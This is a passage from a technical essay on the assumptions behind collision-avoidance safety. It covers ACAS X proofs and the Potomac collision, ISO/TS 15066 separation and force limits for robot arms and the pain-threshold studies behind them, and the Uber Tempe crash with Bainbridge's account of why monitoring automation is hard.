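The model also uses exact positions and speeds, whereas real sensors have errors.

The radar data showed that many crews violate the assumptions about the pilot. The assumption that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant is fairly realistic when only one aircraft receives an advisory, unless the intruder is about to level off. It was badly wrong at Überlingen, where both aircraft left level flight and descended.

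The first safe regions were also too strict for some advisories. "Do not climb faster than 2,000 feet per minute" still permits a climb of 1,900, so on its own it protects only against an aircraft well above. But ACAS X can follow it with a stronger command, so Jeannin and colleagues added a weaker test, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near collision.

When the researchers compared their regions with the table in the then-current version of ACAS X, they found situations in which the table's advice conflicted with the theorem. The test for advisories that ACAS X can correct later also exposed unexpected behaviour. A conflict means that the proof gives no assurance in that situation, not that a collision would follow. In the simple model above, it also means that at least one way of obeying the advisory leads to a near collision. Some conflicts may be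 deliberate, since the designers accepted some risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. The comparison still gives the designers a list of situations to examine, which a simulation of randomly chosen encounters might miss. However, it covered only the table, not the whole of ACAS X as installed in an aircraft.

### Treating the other pilot as an opponent

Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the assumption that the intruder's course is fixed. They modelled the encounter as a game between two players who make independent decisions. In each round, ACAS X issues an advisory and its pilot chooses an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do. The intruder then chooses its own acceleration, and both aircraft move. The pilot wins if no near collision ever happens.

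Although nobody expects the other crew to aim for a collision, its pilots may be confused, or may try to avoid one in a way that makes it more likely. A strategy that works against a hostile intruder also works in these cases. If the intruder helps to avoid the collision, the pilot can use a gentler manoeuvre.

This generality requires a limit on how sharply the intruder may manoeuvre. Suppose that two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, with no limit on its climb rate. It rises 100 feet above a passive intruder in 5 seconds. If the intruder follows it upwards at half that acceleration, the same separation takes 7.1 seconds. If the intruder matches the acceleration, the two aircraft stay at the same height. No strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft, so the theorems require the pilot's own aircraft to be more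 agile than the intruder, which might not be true of an airliner that meets a fighter jet.

The guarantee is also weaker because the proof by Jeannin and colleagues covers every way of obeying an advisory, while the game proofs show only that a manoeuvre exists that will prevent the near collision. The pilot has to fly that manoeuvre, which is hard with a few seconds to act and only a range of permitted climb rates to go by. This is less of a problem for a computer that can calculate the manoeuvre.

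The proofs cover a single advisory that the pilot follows indefinitely, a single advisory over a limited time, and a sequence of advisories. The intruder may change its vertical speed in all three cases, but it may change direction horizontally only in the first. The theorems therefore do not cover an intruder that turns while ACAS X revises its advice, a fairly common situation near airports.

### Drones that respond without a pilot

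ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can command turns as well as climbs and descents, and the aircraft's flight computer can carry them out. A related version, sXu, is for small drones.

If no person has to act, several assumptions in the proofs become specifications that engineers can test before the drone enters service. They can require the flight computer to start the manoeuvre within one second, accelerate at a stated rate and never fly in the direction opposite to the one advised. For an aircraft in level flight that starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, cutting the delay from 5 seconds to 1 adds 100 feet of separation, which equals the vertical limit for a near collision. But if a remote operator has to approve the manoeuvre, the total delay again includes a human's response time, plus the delay of the radio link.

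Automation on one side does not make the other aircraft any more predictable. If a crew is flying it, the drone's designers still need a response model for that crew. They also need the other aircraft to transmit something. The NTSB reproduces an FAA summary of the protection that a crew with TCAS II (the version on airliners) or ACAS Xa gets from different kinds of traffic:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | Protection |
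|---|---|
| No transponder and no ADS-B | None |
| ADS-B broadcasts only | Traffic advisory, with ACAS Xa only |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisory, but only up to 15,500 feet |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Traffic and resolution advisories |
| TCAS II or ACAS Xa with resolution advisories switched on | Traffic advisories and coordinated resolution advisories |

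A crew that gets no alert can still look out of the window for other aircraft. A drone needs radar or cameras to detect an aircraft that transmits nothing, so the safety argument must account for those sensors' errors.

An aircraft can also carry the right equipment and still fail to broadcast. Investigators of the Potomac collision found that eight of the 25 helicopters in one Army battalion had no recent record of ADS-B broadcasts. Seven of the eight had broadcasting switched on, but an incorrect time-source setting prevented it.

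Drone operators can also avoid many conflicts before take-off. In drone traffic management, an operator's software shares which blocks of airspace a flight will occupy and when. If a block overlaps with another operator's, one of the two changes its route or waits. The driverless car and the van share their paths in a similar way, but seconds in advance rather than minutes. The response model is that each drone will stay within its blocks, but wind or a late departure can take it outside them. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and running 20 seconds late is 300 metres from its planned position, so the blocks need generous margins. Aircraft outside the scheme, such as a rescue helicopter on an urgent flight, do not appear in any plan, so the drones still need a way to avoid them in flight.

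### What certification required

Even with a proof about a model, manufacturers need a common technical standard before ACAS X can go into an airliner, because units from different companies have to coordinate with each other. RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, began work on the ACAS Xa standard in 2013 and completed it in 2018.

Eight years later, the NTSB reported that no ACAS Xa system was in operation. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for flights in European airspace. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep building existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

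Most of the evidence on performance comes from simulations in which engineers run the same realistic encounters with TCAS and with ACAS X and compare the results. In FAA studies that the NTSB cites, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%.

Flight tests check a simulation's assumptions about such things as sensor errors and the radio link between two units, but they cannot replace simulation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous encounters, a test team would need to stage about 3,000 such encounters without a failure.

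### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter just before landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB attributed the accident chiefly to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings about it. The board also blamed heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and listed the limits of the collision-avoidance equipment as a contributing factor.

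Only the jet had TCAS. Nineteen seconds before the collision, its crew heard "Traffic, traffic". PSA had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and these pilots were busy with a turning approach at night. Two seconds later, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone on the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked much of the message. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

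TCAS issued no resolution advisory because it suppresses them below 900 feet above the ground during a descent. An aircraft descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots spends roughly its last 70 seconds below that height. The designers set the limit because, with the original equipment, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered commands in those about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce such false alarms, but nobody had lowered the limit.

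As at Überlingen, TCAS worked as specified. This time the fault lay in its altitude limit, which no longer suited an airport where helicopters routinely flew beneath landing jets. The proofs about ACAS X would not have exposed this fault either, because they concern the advice that ACAS X gives. ACAS Xa gives no advice at this height because its designers kept the old limits.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the investigators with different equipment, making at least 100 runs for each combination and varying the sensor errors. The NTSB reports these results:

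| Equipment | Effect compared with the actual equipment |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, limits unchanged | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet with limits unchanged | More than 50% lower |

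Changing the altitude limit in the old system would have helped much more than switching to ACAS Xr with the old limit. ACAS Xr did not do better partly because its draft design issues no alerts below 200 feet. The laboratory expected a significantly larger benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 feet.

These percentages are probably too favourable, because the simulated pilots obeyed every resolution advisory, after 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for any follow-up. A command to climb would have opposed the jet's descent, and pilots in Londner and Moss's data usually did not obey such commands. The NTSB thinks this crew probably would have obeyed, because the airline trained its pilots to follow resolution advisories promptly. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about two people and weak evidence of what other crews would do.

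Lower limits could also bring back needless alerts. Around this airport, aeroplanes and helicopters passed within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month. The simulations covered only one encounter, which ended in a collision, so they cannot show how often ACAS Xa would interrupt a safe landing.

The board therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible and, if so, to require them. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and retrofits for existing ones. The board said helicopters in the busiest airspace should carry ACAS Xr once RTCA has finished the standard.

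Another recommendation was to require ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilot. With a suitable display, the jet's crew would have heard the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds before the collision. But ADS-B In gives no commands, so the pilots must find the other aircraft and decide what to do, which can be difficult at a busy moment. When two crews flew the same approach in a simulator and received the TCAS traffic advisory, one found the workload intolerable and its captain broke off the landing.

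Progress on the recommendations has been slow. In July 2026, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the safety gaps were no closer to a solution. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable in September. One of the 11 concerned ADS-B In. The FAA had not rejected the idea, but according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*, the agency did not indicate whether it would write a rule.

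Congress may now settle that question. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a deal on the ROTOR Act. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, explains that aircraft already required to broadcast ADS-B would also have to receive it by the end of 2031. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that routine military flights would lose their exemption from broadcasting. The bill requires the FAA only to draw up a plan to advance ACAS X, which is much less than the mandatory installation the NTSB called for. The deal is not yet law, but ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that leaders expect to pass it in a larger year-end package.

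## Robot arms that share a workspace with people

TCAS prevents a collision only if a pilot follows its commands, but the safety rules for factory robots rely much less on the worker. They account for someone who walks straight at the machine without trying to avoid it. For decades, factories usually protected such people with a fence.

A conventional industrial arm is heavy and fast, and it repeats its programmed movement whether or not anyone is in the way. A fence keeps people out of reach, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when someone opens it. Engineers have to show that the fence is high enough and that the switch works, but they don't need a model of how the worker will respond. Operators of driverless mining trucks apply the same idea to a whole site. However, a fence takes up floor space and prevents workers from handing parts to the robot. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*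 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites studies in which people working with robots finished a production cycle in as little as half the time people working alone needed.

### What the standards require without a fence

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots in factories (ManufacturingTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025). In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated this specification and, according to Zanella and colleagues, left its contact limits unchanged.

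The new edition also moved away from the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task. A light arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can seriously injure someone when it holds a knife. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes the robot covered by Part 1 as an incomplete machine. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists cybersecurity requirements among the other additions.

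ISO/TS 15066 sets out four ways for a person and a robot to share a workspace:

- *Monitored stop*: the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- *Hand guiding*: the person leads the arm by hand.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops before the two can touch.
- *Power and force limiting*: contact may happen, but the robot moves slowly enough to keep the force below a limit.

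The last two let the robot keep working on its own while a person is nearby, and each has a formula behind it.

### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring requires a minimum distance between the person and the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

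The terms are:

- $S_h$, the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops;
- $S_r$, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake;
- $S_s$, the distance the robot covers while braking;
- $C$, how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it;
- $Z_d$, the uncertainty in the person's measured position;
- $Z_r$, the uncertainty in the robot's position.

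If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer assumes that the person walks directly towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace. If the system takes a time $T_r$ to react and the robot then takes $T_s$ to stop, the person covers a distance $S_h = 1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$ before the robot is still.

If a robot moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4, a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 metres before it stops. The robot covers 0.15 metres before braking and, if it brakes steadily as in the simplified formula of *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, another 0.30 metres while braking. The total is 1.25 metres, to which $C$ and $Z_d$ add a margin that depends on the sensor. $Z_r$ is typically about 0.1 millimetres, which is negligible.

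So 64% of the distance comes from the assumption that the person is walking straight at the robot. Someone standing at a bench with their back to the robot needs only 0.45 metres, and the robot will often slow down for people who are in no more danger than that. ISO/TS 15066 allows a system to use the person's measured speed instead. But the worker at the bench may turn round and start walking within the half second that the robot needs to stop, so a low reading at one moment justifies little reduction in the distance. The assumed walking speed is also too low for someone running at 2.5 m/s, who would need 1.70 metres.

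The robot and the person both keep moving during the reaction time, so each extra tenth of a second adds 0.31 metres to the required distance between them. If camera software usually detects a person in time for a reaction within 0.1 seconds but occasionally needs 0.3, the required distance is always 1.87 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the standards for safety-related control systems require validated worst-case times, including the effects of hardware faults. An average reaction time would be as misleading here as the average response rate was for pilots.

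### Limiting the force of a contact

Power and force limiting assumes that the robot will hit someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites tests in which systems that stop the robot when it detects a contact reacted too slowly to reduce the first spike of force by much. The robot's speed therefore has to be low enough before the impact.

Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed from a simple model. The robot and the body part are two masses, and the flesh between them is a spring. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By then, it has absorbed the energy $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $v$ is the speed at which the two approached each other. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ holds the energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives

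$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $F$ is the largest force permitted on the body part, $k$ is the body part's stiffness, and $\mu$ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the effective masses of the body part, $m_H$, and the robot, $m_R$. ISO/TS 15066 estimates $m_R$ as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the published values. For both the hand and the chest, the limit is 140 N for sustained pressure, and the specification allows twice that for a brief impact. The hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and the chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. In this example, the robot has 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload,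 so $m_R$ is 10 kg.

| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Stiffness | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.36 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 8 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 10 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 10 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.28 m/s |

The robot is allowed to hit a hand that is free to move more than twice as fast as a chest that is free to move, although the force limit is the same for both. The hand is stiffer, which on its own would lower the robot's permitted speed, but it is so light that the robot knocks it aside before the force can build up. The chest moves away slowly because it has much of the body's mass behind it.

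A hand trapped against a table cannot move away. The model treats its mass as infinite, so $\mu$ equals the full 10 kg of the robot. The permitted speed falls to less than an eighth of the value for the free hand and is now lower than the permitted speed for the chest.

ISO/TS 15066 switches from the limit for brief impacts to the one for sustained pressure but, as Zanella and colleagues note, does not make this change to the mass. For the hand in the example, this gives a speed of 0.68 m/s. At that speed, the same model predicts a peak force of about 590 N on a hand that cannot move, more than four times the limit. Their correction seems right, and it matters most for fingers near a fixture or a table edge.

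The specification's wording adds to the difficulty. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how different readings of the specification affect risk assessment, shows that the specification defines a brief ("transient") contact in two ways. One definition depends on whether the body part can recoil, and the other also depends on how long the contact lasts. A short blow to a trapped hand is transient when judged by duration alone but not when judged by recoil, so two competent engineers could apply limits that differ by a factor of two.

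Other researchers complain that the formula makes robots too slow. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit severely conservative, mainly because the formula uses half the moving mass, which is usually more than the effective mass that the person feels. The effective mass depends on the arm's posture and direction of motion. The criticism is fair, but Zanella and colleagues add that in some postures the effective mass is higher than the estimate, and the formula then permits too much speed.

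The paper also objects that ISO/TS 15066 treats every collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not spring apart. This objection is weaker because the force in the model peaks at greatest compression, and what happens afterwards cannot change that peak.

Padding can recover some of the lost speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured the force of collisions with two commercial robots. For one clamping situation, the specification prescribed 0.13 m/s. With a soft skin that triggered the emergency stop on contact, the robot could move at 0.45 m/s and stay within the force limits. A tool such as a narrow gripper lowers the allowable speed because it concentrates the force on a small area, and the specification limits pressure as well as force.

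A robot that relies only on force limiting has to move slowly even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that avoid this by keeping their distance while a person is far away and limiting the force when the person comes close.

### Where the force limits come from

The permitted speed is proportional to $F$, so an error in the force limit produces the same percentage error in the speed. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain that some of the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from an experiment on volunteers. The limits for impacts and for contact with blunt surfaces, which matter most for the examples above, are preliminary and come from a survey of older literature.

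Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pain thresholds of 100 people at 29 points on the body in an experiment for DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organisation, reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014). According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, they held each person still with aids such as vacuum mattresses and used an instrument that pressed on the skin with a measured force. DGUV regards the collisions that remain after a risk assessment as unpleasant events, not injuries, but testers still needed something they could measure, so it chose pain as the criterion.

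The limits correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so three quarters of people will already feel some pain when contact with the robot reaches the limit.

Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 body locations to replace the preliminary values. For slow pressure, an operator turned a crank that pushed a contact piece against the skin, and the volunteer pressed a switch when the pressure became slightly painful. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they would not tense their muscles before the impact. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the limit for the neck is an estimate.

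The tests produced about 29,000 measurements. For a blunt impact on the chest, Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 110 N, compared with 280 N in ISO/TS 15066. In the earlier example, this lowers the permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s. For the hand, the proposed limits range from 250 to 390 N depending on the spot, and most are close to or above the existing 280 N.

They also found that thresholds differ between men and women in some body regions. In their model, men's thresholds for a blunt impact on the breastbone are about 1.7 times as high as women's. The proposed limits are for a workforce that is 70% male, so they would be too high for a team of women at places like the breastbone.

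Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, ran a similar pendulum experiment on 37 men aged 19 to 32. They left the arm or leg free to move and used two aluminium shapes, a cylinder and a narrower wedge. These are the resulting limits for impacts, all at the 75th percentile except those of ISO/TS 15066, which come from the literature:

| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge | Behrens and colleagues |
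|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N | 115 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N | 204 N |

Every measured value is below the official limit, but the values differ between experiments by a factor of up to 2.4. The shape of the striking surface explains part of this difference. Behrens and colleagues also strapped the body part down and included women among their participants. A single force limit per body part probably cannot be right for every robot.

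Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz experiment with the same contact piece and a control group of 11 people. The Mainz pressure thresholds were on average almost three times as high as theirs. Eleven people are too few to settle what the thresholds are, but a Korean experiment on 90 men came much closer to the control group's values. The Mainz data are also inconsistent with each other. For the abdomen, the reported peak pressure of 335 N/cm² should correspond to a force of about 335 N on a contact piece of that size, but the reported force was 36 N. This mismatch suggests a measurement error.

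The existing limits probably prevent injury in most cases but do not prevent pain, which is less protection than promised in ISO/TS 15066. None of these studies shows that the limits allow serious injuries. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, but the most that volunteers could bear was above them, and even at that level only very few had minor bruises. No volunteer tested by Behrens and colleagues was injured, and Han and colleagues saw only reddened skin, in two cases. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain starts. For the chest, that would be about 330 N, which is above the limit of 280 N.

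These experiments used healthy adults and contact pieces without sharp edges, so they reveal little about the worst accidents. According to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, the most common injuries from industrial robots come from clamping and squeezing, which is another reason to take trapped hands seriously.

### Two robots that exchange their paths

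The required distance hardly changes if a second robot arm, also moving at 1.5 m/s, replaces the person in the separation example. If the first robot has no data on the second arm's planned movements, it must allow for that arm swinging towards it at any moment. The second arm covers 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 metres while the first one reacts and stops, and the required distance is 1.20 metres, only 0.05 metres less than for a person.

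Two robots can work much closer together if each sends the other its planned path, with a time for every position. The first robot can then keep its own stopping distance, 0.45 metres, from every position on the second robot's path for the next half second. It also needs an allowance for how far the second robot may be from its plan. If their clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds, this allowance is 15 millimetres, so the total is about 0.47 metres. If the second robot is heading for the first, its planned positions are up to 0.75 metres closer, and most of the saving in distance disappears.

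In the response model, the other robot now either follows the path it has sent or brakes along it. Engineers can require this behaviour and then verify it, which they cannot do with a person's walking speed, but the assumption needs evidence that was not needed for the encounter with a person.

Engineers first have to show how far the robots' clocks can drift apart, including after a restart, and that the robots stop if the difference becomes too large. If the clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second will be 15 centimetres from the position the other robot predicts, and neither robot would detect a fault in its own movement.

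Messages can also fail to arrive. If each plan covers the next second and a robot needs half a second to stop, a robot that receives no new plan must start braking no later than half a second after the last one it received was sent. This works only if the other robot never changes a plan it has already sent, except to brake. Testers can check this by cutting the connection at many points in the movement, and the rule is simple enough for formal verification.

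Correct path data may be the hardest to guarantee. A message that arrives on time can still describe the wrong path. If a robot picks up a part that sticks out by 0.40 metres and its software still calculates the path for an empty gripper, the error uses up nearly all of the 0.47 metres. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* calculates the full volume that a robot could occupy during a stop, including the tool and anything attached to it. This calculation depends on accurate data about the tool, the load and the brakes, so someone has to check those data whenever a factory changes its product.

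Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a simpler scheme for driverless carts that pass a robot arm. The arm carries a thermal camera, and if nothing in view is warmer than 24 °C, it treats the approaching object as a machine and sets $S_h$ to zero. They calculate that this can reduce the required distance by more than half, and they argue that a collision between machines causes only financial loss.

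Mistaking a person for a cart is more dangerous in this scheme than mistaking a cart with a hot motor for a person, because the arm keeps moving at full speed instead of slowing down. One of the two cameras tested could not distinguish a person from the empty room beyond 2 metres, and the published trial used only one person, who was 1.83 metres tall. A person may also be walking behind the cart. It would be safer to assume a person is present unless the cart identifies itself by radio and other sensors confirm that nobody is near it.

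### New law and robots that have to balance

In the European Union, legislation sets the binding requirements for robots, and manufacturers use standards to show that their robots comply. On 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour".

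A laser scanner that stops an arm when someone comes within a fixed distance is clearly outside this category. A camera system that has learned to recognise people may be inside it, though it is less clear whether the category includes software that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The regulation also requires protection against tampering with safety-related software and data, which matters for two robots that rely on each other's messages because a forged path is as dangerous as a wrong one.

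Humanoid robots fit the existing standards badly. Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home. In a factory, a humanoid is hard to stop safely because a robot on two legs falls over if it loses power. Both formulas above assume an arm bolted to something solid, which stays in place after an emergency stop.

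A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could land on someone well over a metre from its feet, which would more than double the separation distance in the example. Force limiting does not solve the problem either. At the limit of 280 N, the chest in the spring model absorbs about 1.6 joules. A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 500 joules when it falls. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even a very small fraction would be enough to exceed the limit.

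The fallback for such a robot therefore has to be an action, such as crouching or sitting down, and the motors, sensors and balance software have to keep working until that action is complete. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or on wheels. Until that standard is finished, the use of a humanoid in a factory is easiest to justify if a fence separates it from people.

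## Drivers who supervise automated cars

An automated car with a supervising driver depends on the driver to step in when the software cannot handle a situation, whereas the rules for robot arms protect workers even if they do nothing to avoid the machine.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the driver's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and intervene without a prompt. A United Nations regulation on "driver control assistance systems" covers this type. At Level 3, the driver may look away, for instance to watch a film on the car's screen, but has to take back control when the car prompts them. The response model is therefore a driver who notices the hazard at Level 2 and one who responds to a prompt in time at Level 3.

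A test car with a safety operator needs the same constant supervision as a Level 2 car, even if its developers eventually want it to drive without an operator.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

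| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
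| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Endsley's terms, the car perceived the woman but did not understand or anticipate her movement.

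The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted the operator that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

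The speeds in the NTSB's data imply that about 22 metres remained when the pause began. On that road the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g, enough to stop from 43 mph (69 km/h) in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. But Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s², which requires nearly 27 metres, and took 1.4 seconds to build up to that rate. Within those limits, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph. The pause mattered less than the four seconds the software had already lost. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though Uber's engineers knew by then which crash the software had to avoid.

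The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get across, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system would probably have done somewhat worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

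The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. This estimate may be slightly too short, because the board appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact. A car that brakes evenly to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. Based on distance, an operator could have started braking about 0.7 seconds later than the board assumed.

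The car's software detected the pedestrian but did not identify what she was doing. The operator would probably have understood at a glance, but was not looking. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing camera.

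### Why monitoring is a hard job

Uber relied on a person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained 35 years earlier why this tends to fail. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators oversee automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge's first argument, which cites experiments on vigilance, is that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to these events, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

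The second argument is that operators lose skill they don't use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. A good operator who has only monitored for months may perform like a beginner, yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process and controlling it takes more skill than normal. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Some of those who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

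A driver who has to take over a car has a few seconds to do it. However, not all of the evidence about monitoring applies directly to driving. The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply exactly, because a driver has more to look at than someone watching a steady dial. The Tempe operator had also chosen to watch a show, which is different from trying to concentrate and failing. The NTSB nevertheless treats her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. It seems plausible that she would have been less tempted by her phone if the car had needed more help.

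Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the automatic response must be reliable. If engineers cannot make it reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. For slower failures, operators can keep their skills through regular manual control or simulator practice. Cars are a fairly favourable case because, unlike aircraft in flight, they can usually stop.

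### How long a takeover takes

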